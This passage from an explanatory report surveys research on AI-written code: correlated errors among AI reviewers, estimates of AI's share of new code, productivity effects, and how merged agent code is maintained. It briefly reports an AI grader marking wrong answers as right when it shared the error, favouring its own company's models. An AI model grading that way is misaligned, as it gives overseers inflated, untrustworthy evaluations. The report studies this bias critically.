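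*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) summarises work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that LLM answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's answers, even after allowing for how the answers were structured. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), model answers in several languages form dense clusters, while human answers to the same prompts spread thinly over the same region. There is therefore stronger evidence that model answers are more alike than people's than that they are nearly identical. In a shared system, this similarity leaves fewer alternative designs or arguments to fall back on if the common one proves mistaken.

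### Why a similar reviewer adds little

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of flaws. If their misses are independent, 1% of flaws get past both. If they miss exactly the same flaws, 10% get past both, and the second review catches nothing new. In between, the share that gets past both is 1% plus 9% times the correlation between their misses, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%.

An AI reviewer may miss more flaws when it is similar to the AI that wrote the code. A coding agent that tests and rereads its work before submitting it has already removed many of the flaws it can recognise, and the remaining flaws include mistakes it takes for correct code. A reviewer built on the same model will probably accept many of those mistakes, even if it catches 90% of flaws in a standard test. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they used one model to grade others. The grader marked wrong answers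 as right when it would have given the same wrong answer, which inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from its own company.

Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. They then divided the number of judges by the bracket from the variance formula, using the correlation between judges' errors for *c*. The result is the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applies this measure to rough numerical estimates, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) uses a related one for models that answer questions about images.

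| Group | Equivalent number of independent members |
|---|---|
| Ten judges, from five open models with two prompts each | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges | 1.4 |
| 17 models answering questions about images | 2.9 |
| 30 estimates from one small model | 1.1 |
| 30 estimates from different small models | 1.65 |

The three judges in the second row come from different developers and were each right 91% to 93% of the time, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The average correlation between models can understate how often they all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 leading models in a group were wrong on the same 3.3% of questions, about thirty times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from their average correlation.

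A reviewing model from another developer can help if it is good enough. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write programs for 116 contest problems and another read them and rewrite any it chose to, without running any code. The table shows the share of programs that passed hidden tests after this review.

| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
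|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts considerably when it reviewed them, and Claude improved those drafts slightly more. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three and broke thirteen. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than its independence, and Claude working alone did at least as well as any pairing.

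In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether different reviewers find different errors, using 30 pieces of code and text by Claude Opus 4.6 with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, less than the roughly 64% expected if the two models' misses were independent. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may again come from GPT-5.4's greater ability.

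The evidence is weak. It comes from a single author's preprint, the automatic scorer was not audited, and nobody can check the same-model records against the original output. The planted errors may also understate the value of using a different model as the reviewer. Claude inserted them knowing they were errors, so they don't include mistakes that a writer and a same-model reviewer would both take for correct.

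Choosing a reviewer only for its independence can also reduce accuracy. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, weaker open models shared few errors with the leading ones, and adding five of them to six leading models doubled the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three leading judges from different developers.

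An AI reviewer may also replace a human one. According to TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*, a survey by the testing company TestMu AI found that 29% of teams using a second LLM as a judge shipped code they did not understand, compared with 15% of other teams. Teams that write more code with AI may also be more likely to review it with AI, so the survey does not show that the AI judge caused the difference.

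### When a shared flaw is easier to fix

Correlated errors can also be easier to find and repair. Suppose the same bad habit has introduced a flaw into 60 of 1,000 changes. A reviewer who can recognise the flaw and reads 50 changes at random has a more than 95% chance of seeing it, and can then search for the same pattern to find other instances. If the 1,000 changes instead contain ten unrelated flaws, reading 50 will uncover an average of 0.5 flaws, and finding one doesn't help the reviewer find the others.

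However, the person or tool that finds the first instance must not share the writer's blind spot, and the flaw must be searchable. A search can match misuse of a particular function, but not an unwritten assumption about who can reach the network. Each owner also has to search its own code, and attackers can search too. The feature lists that Kordonsky and colleagues compiled would help both owners and attackers.

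Invented package names are an easy case for defenders, because a registry can block a name once for the users of every model. Churilov sent an earlier, longer list of names to PyPI Security, which protects the Python registry, and to Socket, a security company. The list was then public by mistake for six months. The study found no rise in registrations during that time, but it could have detected only a large one. Packages appeared under about 1% of all the invented names in those months, and at least one of the packages was malicious. PyPI Security replied that its existing rules left 41 of the reported names open for anyone to register.

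## How much new software is written by AI

Flaws that models share matter most where models write much of the code. Published estimates of AI's share of new code range from roughly 5% to 90%, largely because they measure different things.

Suppose a team merges 100 pull requests in a month. A coding agent writes 40 of them, with 150 lines each, but leaves its label on only 30. Programmers write another 20 with an autocomplete tool, with 100 lines each, and half of those lines are the tool's suggestions. They write the last 40 by hand, with 50 lines each. The team could truthfully report any of these figures as AI's share of the month's work:

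| What the team counts | AI share |
|---|---|
| Pull requests with an agent's label | 30% |
| Pull requests that an agent wrote | 40% |
| Pull requests with any AI-written lines | 60% |
| Lines that AI wrote | 70% |
| Lines in pull requests with any AI-written lines | 80% |

All five figures are for new code. If the program already had a million lines, the 7,000 lines that AI wrote that month are 0.7% of the whole.

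### What companies report

The highest figures come from companies reporting on their own code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in a post on 22 April 2026 that about 75% of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn (Singh, *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says*). Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives 25% for 2024. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May.

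A company can see its own private code, including autocomplete suggestions that leave no public trace. But outsiders cannot check the result, and both companies sell AI coding tools. Pichai also gives no unit, so the 75% could be a share of lines, characters or changes. Fraga (2026) reports in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz sentido no Google* that by October 2026 Pichai thought the percentage was no longer relevant, and Google was tracking productivity and quality instead.

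*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is an outside study of internal records from an unnamed mid-sized business-software company. The company puts a "created-by-ai" label on pull requests that it attributes to AI. The label was rare before June 2025 but was on about 90% of pull requests by April 2026. The researchers could not observe how the company decides which pull requests to label.

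### Labels that tools leave behind

Researchers can search public code for signs that a coding agent took part. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) looked for these signs in the account that made the change, the author's name, the author's e-mail address, and any line in the commit message naming a co-author. They found traces of 29 tools.

Such searches raise few false alarms. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) used the first quarter of 2024, before agents were in use, as a control period, and its detection methods matched no pull requests from that quarter. By the end of the study, they matched 17% of merged pull requests, in samples of 54,000 to 162,000 per quarter.

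The searches miss a lot, however. As *Agentic Much?* (2026) explains, autocomplete leaves no explicit trace in a repository. Programmers can also commit an agent's work under their own names. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that Claude Code alone had signed or written more than 5% of all public commits on GitHub by early 2026, and describes this as almost certainly an undercount of AI-assisted coding. The paper also compared public traces with GitHub's internal records for November 2025. The traces identified only 24.2% of the people who used autonomous agents, but captured 72.9% of their agent activity.

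A label can also overstate AI's part, since it marks the whole commit even if a person rewrote half of it.

*Agentic Much?* estimates that between 22.2% and 28.7% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by 21 February 2026. This is a share of projects, so a project that used an agent once may count the same as one that uses it for everything.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) used AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub, to select 489 popular Python projects, and collected their closed pull requests up to 20 November 2025. Agents had written 9,428 of the 220,612, or 4.3%. Every project in the sample had at least one agent-written pull request, so the labelled share across all popular Python projects would be lower. OpenAI's Codex wrote 6,057 of the 9,428 and Claude Code only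 219, but the ranking of the agents depends on the collection.

Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), by contrast, attributes 77% of visible agent output on public GitHub to Claude Code. It counted 136.1 million labelled commits and pull requests as of 28 August 2026. Growth in the use of Claude Code may explain some of the difference, but the units also differ. Amplifying counts pull requests for Codex but commits for Replit's agent, which makes one for every prompt, so agents that commit often look larger. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues identified Codex by branch name, but Claude Code only by a co-author line that users can leave out of the pull request text.

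### Guessing authorship from style

A classifier can look for AI-written code that isn't labeled. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti and colleagues trained one on Python functions, which are named blocks of code. The human examples dated from 2018, before capable generative models existed. To make the AI examples, they had one LLM describe a human-written function in English and a second LLM write a function from that description, so the classifier learned to tell apart human and AI code that did the same job.

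*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), the dataset accompanying the published paper, covers more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers and estimates that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. The US data end in 2024, before coding agents spread. The paper's 2025 version estimated the share at 28% for the most experienced programmers and 41% for those who had just joined GitHub.

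This method captures autocomplete and pasted chatbot answers, which labels miss. But it covers only one language, and it can become less accurate as models change. Suppose a classifier recognises 85% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If AI writes 29% of functions, the classifier flags 28.2%, and a researcher who knows both error rates can calculate the true 29%. If new models write in a less recognisable style and the classifier catches only half of their functions, it flags 18%. Correcting with the old error rates then gives an estimate of 16%, although AI still writes 29%. If programmers pick up habits from AI code, the classifier would flag more human-written functions, which would raise the estimate.

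### What programmers say

Surveys can cover private code at many companies, but they rely on respondents' estimates. In a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). "Significantly assisted" can include code that a person wrote after asking a chatbot for advice. If the 42% is a plain average over respondents, a programmer who wrote 100 lines counts as much as one who wrote 10,000.

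Other surveys measure how much developers use AI, which is weak evidence of how much code it writes. He and colleagues cite one by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which more than 70% of developers used AI daily in 2026.

Some AI-generated code is thrown away. Help Net Security's *AI coding boom exposes cracks in cloud development* describes a survey of developers by LocalStack, which sells tools for testing cloud software. Sixty-five percent said their teams generated at least twice as much code as before they adopted AI, but respondents estimated that nearly 40% of AI-generated code never reaches production.

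### How much more gets merged

A rising AI share does not necessarily mean more code, because AI could replace typing that people would have done anyway. A study by He and colleagues offers a direct test, following 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

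To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times, which began with a jump of about 12% and grew as people used the tools more. The size is uncertain because two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

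The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that the gain did not come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a target. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The number of pull requests that fix bugs rose to 2.6 times its earlier level, a faster increase than for any other kind the researchers describe. The data do not show whether those fixes repaired old defects or defects in the new AI-written code.

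The company's number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Reverts and follow-up fixes did not become more frequent, though these are coarse measures of quality.

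The company was an unusually favourable case because it had many new repositories and did not limit spending on AI tools. Adoption raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found no reliable jump in monthly commits after open-source projects adopted AI. This may be compatible with large gains for individuals, who can put their extra output into other projects.

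### Why releases grow less than code

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through the stages between writing code and releasing a program. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active a year earlier, because an apparent non-user in the same year might be using AI privately. The table shows the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
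|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Their headline figures, 180% more commits but only 30% more releases, add together the effects of successive generations of tools. The 180% includes a further 34% from agents that work on their own, which cannot publish releases. The sums also combine different people, since the autocomplete users adopted their tools in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. The release figure is the least certain, because it covers only the minority of developers who had published releases shortly before adopting the tools. Among them, Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while Codex users showed almost no change.

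The researchers explain the shrinking gains by human work at each stage. Somebody has to review the pull requests and test the product, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. They express this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of another, and estimate it at 0.25, a low value. Under their estimates, if the input to a stage grows by a factor *x* and the human work there stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of

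(0.75 *x*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula five times gives gains of 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9%, the last being for releases, where the measured gain was 10%. Even if *x* were unlimited at the first stage, releases would still gain only about 9%, so in this model writing code even faster achieves almost nothing unless AI also takes over some of the later work. Agents that open pull requests already do some of that work, and their gains at the middle stages exceed what the formula predicts. The researchers call the model highly stylised, and it has only two parameters, fitted to five data points.

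A count of releases can also understate what developers deliver, since one release may contain far more than it used to. It leaves out code that has been merged but not released, even though later changes have to work with that code.

The number of new apps on Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on Apple's store, Google's store or the Chrome Web Store, and the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps are worse or users have not found them.

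## What happens to AI-written code after it is merged

Merged code needs maintenance even if it is never released. Several research groups have tracked AI-written code in public GitHub projects after it was merged, and their results seem to conflict. In one study, lines written by AI agents needed bug fixes about 50% more often than lines written by humans. In another, teams reverted one agent's changes about half as often as human changes. But the researchers measured different outcomes in different projects and used different comparison groups.

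### Flaws that enter and flaws that stay

Liu and colleagues identified AI-written commits in public code by the traces that AI tools leave, then examined what those commits did to the code. Their final set holds 302,579 commits by five assistants (Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin) in 6,299 repositories, each with at least 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. They ran static analysis on the changed files before and after each commit, and counted an issue as introduced only if it was new and was on a line the commit had changed.

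All 484,366 issues came from 27,677 commits, about 9% of the total, which introduced an average of 17.5 issues each. About 89% of the issues were code smells, which make code harder to maintain without breaking it, such as an error handler that catches every failure and silently ignores it. Another 6% were mistakes that can make the program fail, and 4.7% were risky security patterns. Two of the researchers checked 99 of the issues by hand and judged about 86% to be real.

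Some of these issues disappeared within hours and others lasted for months. In one project, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, and the maintainer took more than three weeks to add the definition. In another, Devin added a web request with no time limit in December 2024, so the program could wait forever for a server that did not answer. The request was still there in the latest version the researchers examined.

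Of the 464,900 traced issues, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share was similar for issues less than three months old (21.3%) and more than nine months old (22.8%). If issues had kept disappearing at the rate of the first three months, only about 1% of the oldest would have remained. A constant repair rate, as in the simple stock model, therefore doesn't fit these data. Most issues seem to disappear soon after they arrive and the rest to stay, although the older and newer issues also come from different projects and tools.

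Not all the missing issues were fixed on purpose. An issue counted as gone if someone deleted or rewrote the whole file. The researchers also scanned side branches, so some issues may never have reached the main version.

The number of surviving issues rose from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026. Much of that increase reflects the number of commits, nearly half of which were less than three months old when the researchers traced them.

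AI commits also fixed 439,817 existing code smells while introducing 432,748, a net reduction of about 7,000. But they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed, a net increase of roughly 7,500. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because smells follow simple, repetitive patterns, while fixing a security issue requires understanding how the program uses its data.

The study has no human control group, so it can't show whether people would have left fewer issues behind. Programmers can use AI without leaving a trace, and the researchers did not trust any sample of supposedly human commits. The study mainly compares AI assistants with each other, and the share of commits with at least one issue ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. It also cites older research which found that code smells can linger for a long time in human-written code too.

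Two other studies did compare security patterns in agent and human code, with opposite results. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) ran a security scanner on every commit in 182 repositories over about a year. Per line of source code, agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many findings as human commits, and 1.51 times as many of the most severe kind. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for eight kinds of risky pattern and found at least one in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Much of the gap came from passwords and keys written directly into the code, which appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of human ones.

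Longer pull requests are more likely to contain at least one risky pattern, even if they are written just as carefully. In Kraishan's data, the median human pull request had 52 lines and the median Claude Code pull request had 495. If one line in 1,000 contained a risky pattern, about 5% of 52-line pull requests would have at least one, compared with 39% of 495-line pull requests. Claude Code had the highest actual share of any agent, 9.5%. Size does not explain agents' overall advantage, since pull requests by Codex, the largest group, were slightly longer than human ones. But when Kraishan compared patterns per line, the difference between each agent and the human group was negligible.

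### How soon somebody changes the code

Researchers often use survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, to compare what happens to agent and human code after it is merged. A line "survives" until a later commit changes or deletes it. The hazard is the rate at which this happens at a given moment among the lines that have survived so far. The hazard ratio is the hazard for agent lines divided by the hazard for human lines. If a project changes or deletes 1% of its surviving human lines in some week, a hazard ratio of 1.5 means that it changes or deletes 1.5% of its surviving agent lines that week. The method also includes lines that nobody has changed yet, counting them as unchanged up to the last day of observation.

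Xia and Miller tracked every line that people and agents added to the 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026, and compared agent and human lines within the same project. The hazard ratio for any change, agent relative to human, was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), so agent code may change somewhat less often than human code or considerably more often. At the end of the period, 76% of agent lines and 66% of human lines were unchanged, but the agent lines were younger on average and had had less time to change.

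The reasons for the changes differed more clearly. The hazard ratio for corrective work (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts) was 1.49, with an interval from 1.05 to 2.12. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines, a difference of 13 lines per thousand. This is consistent with the hazard ratio of 1.51 for bug fixes alone.

Agent-written lines can need more bug fixes without changing more often overall, because other kinds of commits change them less. Commits that only adjust formatting, version numbers or build settings were significantly less likely to change them. Bug fixes are also a small part of all changes to code.

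*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports a more favourable result. It followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories until the end of 2025. When every pull request had the same weight, agent code changed later than human code in the same projects (hazard ratio 0.83). The difference was no longer statistically significant when every line had the same weight.

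The researchers explain the effect of weighting with an invented project that has 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later. Each of the other 99 adds ten lines that nobody changes. Measured by lines, people changed 91% of the project's new code, but measured by pull requests, they changed 1%. In the study's actual data, a single pull request supplied about 42% of the lines that Devin wrote.

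*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) compares all later commits to 508 files that agents created in 100 repositories with those to 508 human-created files from the same repositories and months. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many commits as the human files, but the gap narrowed from the fourth month. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of the changes to agents' files and 16.8% of the changes to human files. New features made up 21.8% of the changes to agents' files and 15.1% of the changes to human files.

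Sawada and colleagues warn that the low number of commits does not prove quality. Developers may avoid a file because they find it hard to understand, and some files may hardly be used. A file that nobody runs would look stable even if it had a serious flaw.

Reverts are a stronger sign of trouble than ordinary changes. In the 90 days after the merge, Kraishan found a revert rate of 11.5% for human pull requests, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the human rate. Kraishan concludes that the choice of agent matters more than whether an agent or a person wrote the code.

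The measure is rough, however. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages of later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most. This method can miss bad code that a team rewrites without mentioning a revert, and it can count a revert of somebody else's change to the same file. The Codex comparison also includes projects that supplied no human pull requests. It covers 17,756 Codex pull requests, but the 810 projects with human pull requests contained only 9,750 agent pull requests of any kind, so at least 8,000 of the Codex pull requests come from projects with no measured human rate.

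### Who does the repairs

Sawada and colleagues found that people made 83% of the later commits to agents' files. In Xia and Miller's data, nearly half of the changes to agents' lines came from agents, though people still made more than half of the bug fixes. Part of the difference probably comes from how the two studies identified agents. Sawada and colleagues checked only the name on the account that made the commit, so Claude Code's work counted as human if a programmer committed it under their own name. Xia and Miller also checked whether the commit named an AI tool as co-author.

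Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tried several ways of counting on one dataset and found each time that people made most of the changes to agent code. When an agent did change agent code, it was almost always the same product that had written the code, so it may well have been prone to missing the same errors.

### What happens to the whole project

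*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined how agents affect the rest of a project, which comparing lines of code cannot show. It studied 806 GitHub projects that began to use Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and dated adoption by the first commit that touched a Cursor configuration file. It compared them with 1,380 projects that had no such file and had shown similar activity over the preceding months.

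Like the study of pull requests at one company, the Cursor study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters. The method is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The comparison projects may also have used other AI tools, so the estimate describes what Cursor added to ordinary practice at the time.

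The adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Static analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both stayed higher. Complexity still rose after the researchers accounted for the faster output, so the larger amount of code does not fully explain the increase. In a further model, growth in warnings and complexity led to slower development later. A project could therefore lose the speed it had gained even if no single change caused serious damage.

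Most of these projects were small. Half had three contributors or fewer, and half had no more than 51 stars. Most adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when its agent was new or not yet the default. The results come from early adopters and may not hold for larger teams or current agents.

Xia and Miller looked for a similar build-up by comparing the share of each project's code that agents had written by the end of one month with the share of commits that were corrective in the next. A rise of 10 percentage points in the agents' share was associated with about 8% higher odds that a commit was corrective. If 20% of a project's commits were corrective, 8% higher odds would bring that to about 21.3%. The increase also appeared among commits by people alone. The association may not be causal, since a project that is growing rapidly might both use more agents and fix more bugs.

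Review may explain some of the variation between projects. In Xia and Miller's data, the agent hazard ratio was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests merged without review. This is consistent with reviewers catching flaws that would otherwise need a later fix. But the estimate was barely statistically significant, and the model, which included six project characteristics, explained only 6% of the variation.

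### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in when the AI code arrived, in their choice of projects and in what they compared it with.

| Study | When the AI code arrived | Projects | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Mostly mid-2025 to March 2026 | 6,299 with at least 100 stars | None |
| Xia and Miller | May 2025 to May 2026 | 182 with sustained agent use | Lines in the same project |
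| Rahman and colleagues, *Will It Survive?* | Up to August 2025 | 215 | Lines in the same project |
| Kraishan | December 2024 to July 2025 | 2,807 with more than 100 stars | Pull requests from 810 of the projects |
| Sawada and colleagues | December 2024 to July 2025 | 100 with more than 100 stars | Files in the same project |
| He and colleagues | Mostly August 2024 to March 2025 | 806 with at least 10 stars | Similar projects without Cursor |

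The three studies with the most favourable results, by Rahman, Kraishan and Sawada and their colleagues, all use AIDev, the dataset of agent pull requests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. AIDev ends in the summer of 2025, when coding agents had been available for only a few months. But the age of the agents doesn't by itself explain why the studies disagree. In *Will It Survive?*, Devin's code lasted about as long as human code overall, and longer among pull requests merged after mid-May 2025. That suggests improvement, although Xia and Miller's less favourable data also begin that May.

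The difference in observation length does not explain much either. Kraishan followed code for 90 days, and Xia and Miller followed it for up to a year, but the gap in bug fixes in Xia and Miller's data appeared almost immediately after the merge.

Differences between projects could produce a large gap between the revert rates of agents and people even if their code were equally good. Suppose that one project reverts 4% of all changes and another reverts 12%, whoever wrote them. If 80% of the agents' changes are in the first project and 80% of the human changes are in the second, the overall rates are 5.6% for agents and 10.4% for people. Agents' changes would seem to be reverted about half as often, although agents and people have the same rate within each project. This could partly explain Codex's low revert rate, because so many of its pull requests come from projects without a human comparison.

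Even within one set of projects, whether AI code appears to change sooner than human code can depend on how researchers measure it. In *Revisiting*, Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of the analysis on the same code, varying, for example, the unit of analysis and how they followed a line through later commits. They separated Devin, which works more autonomously, from agents that developers supervise more closely. Code from the supervised agents, mostly Copilot, changed no sooner than human code in almost every version.

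The result for Devin depended on how the researchers estimated uncertainty. When they treated lines as independent, Devin's code changed significantly sooner than human code in 15 of 22 versions of the analysis. But one commit can rewrite thousands of lines in a project at once, so those lines provide much less evidence than the same number of separate decisions. When the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 versions still showed a significant difference, no more than when they randomly shuffled the agent and human labels.

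The reason for a change is also hard to measure. Keyword rules can mislead, because a rule that looks for "auth", as in "authentication", also matches "Co-authored-by", which introduces a co-author in a commit message. Rahman and colleagues compared automatic classifiers with 618 human-assigned labels, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. LLM classifiers scored between 0.69 and 0.72, about as high as the agreement between two people, while keyword rules scored 0.38.

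They then applied five published designs to their own data. In each, changing a single choice was enough to change the result. With Xia and Miller's design, they too found no significant difference in how soon code changed, but whether agent code needed more corrective work depended on the classifier. Xia and Miller's classifier used rules and passed unclear cases to an LLM. Their check of it found an agreement of 0.94, but used 100 commits labelled by one of them. The 49% figure is therefore less certain than the finding that agent code doesn't change sooner overall.

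The human comparison groups probably contain some unlabelled AI code, which makes the two groups look more alike. The agent groups also contain human code. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 merged agent pull requests from AIDev. The agent made all the substantive changes in 67% of them, a person made all the substantive changes in 6%, and both contributed in 22%. The rest were unclear.

None of the studies assigned tasks at random. People choose what to hand to an agent, and if they choose small, well-specified jobs, the agent's code will last longer for reasons that have little to do with its quality. How long code lasts also depends on the file it is in. Rahman and colleagues tried to predict which files with agent code would need changes, using either the code itself or the file's size and recent history. Given one file that later changed and one that did not, the model using the code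 rated the first as more likely to change 70% of the time, and the model using size and history did so 78% of the time.

A fairer comparison would give agents and people the same tasks. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) have published a plan for one, *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, but no results yet. They will take issues that human developers resolved before 2021, restore each program to its state before the fix, and ask agents to solve the same issue without seeing the human solution. They will then compare the two versions using static analysis. The agents may still have an advantage, because the original fixes have been public for years and may be in their training data. The experiment also cannot show how a real team would have maintained the agents' code, since no team ever merged it.

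### The same quality and a larger stock

In the simple stock model, a larger number of changes outweighed a lower flaw rate. The field data can illustrate the possible effect on repair work. Suppose people merge 100,000 lines into a program in half a year, and 2.7% of the lines need a bug fix within 180 days, the human rate in Xia and Miller's data. The team then has 2,700 lines to fix. Suppose agents also add 100,000 lines in the same half-year.

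| Bug-fix rate of the agents' lines | Lines to fix, human and agent |
|---|---|
| Half the human rate (1.35%) | 4,050 |
| The human rate (2.7%) | 5,400 |
| The agent rate in Xia and Miller's data (4.0%) | 6,700 |

The repair work grows in every row. It would stay at 2,700 lines only if the agents' code never needed fixing. If their 100,000 lines replace human ones instead of adding to them, agents that match human quality leave the repair work unchanged, and better ones reduce it.

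Comparing flaws per line can also make an agent look better than it is if it writes more code than it needs. If an agent uses 150 lines for a feature that a person would write in 100, and both have the same rate of flaws per line, the agent's feature has 50% more flaws. The first studies to follow merged code mostly compare lines, files or pull requests, and none measures flaws per feature.

More code may still be worth having if the additional features are useful and somebody can keep up with the repairs. Repairs have not kept up with the issues that Liu and colleagues tracked. If about 23% of issues continue to remain in the code, every 100,000 issues that AI commits introduce will add about 23,000 to the total, even if the commits get no worse.

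## Experiments in which agents extend their own earlier code

Field studies cannot show how much of a program's later problems come from its earlier code, because the projects, tasks and people all vary at once. In 2026, several research groups set up experiments in which a coding agent works through a series of bounded tasks on one program, with each task starting from the code that earlier tasks left.

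*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems divided into 196 steps called checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. At the first checkpoint, an agent receives a specification and an empty folder. At each later one, a new agent receives a new specification and the folder as the previous agent left it. The new agent cannot see the earlier conversation, and the benchmark resets everything outside the folder, including installed packages. An early decision can therefore affect a later checkpoint only through the code.

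The specifications describe only the commands or requests that the program accepts and the output it must return. The agents decide which functions to write and how to divide the program into files. They see some examples of correct output but none of the tests, because tests can reveal a suitable structure and the researchers wanted to see which structure the agents would choose.

In one problem, the agent writes a program that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the program takes a folder and a list of search rules and reports every match in Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++. The third adds patterns that match the structure of code instead of its exact text, the fourth adds finer selection rules and automatic corrections, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that gives every language the same interface from the start only has to add the new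 languages, while one that spreads Python-specific logic through the program has to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

Each checkpoint has new tests plus the tests from all earlier checkpoints. The strict score counts a checkpoint only if the program passes all of them, so an early mistake that is never repaired makes every later checkpoint fail. If an agent had a 70% chance of getting each new checkpoint right and never repaired a mistake, it would pass 70% of first checkpoints but only 17% of fifth ones under the strict score. The researchers therefore also report an isolated score, which leaves out the repeated tests, and a core score, which covers only behaviour that the specification states or shows.

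### Measuring erosion and verbosity

The researchers measure the condition of the code separately from its correctness. Their measure of erosion starts from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no decisions has a complexity of 1, and each "if" or loop adds 1. Functions with more paths are harder to follow and need more test cases.

A function's mass is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has three functions:

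| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| B | 6 | 100 | 6 × 10 = 60 |
| C | 12 | 100 | 12 × 10 = 120 |

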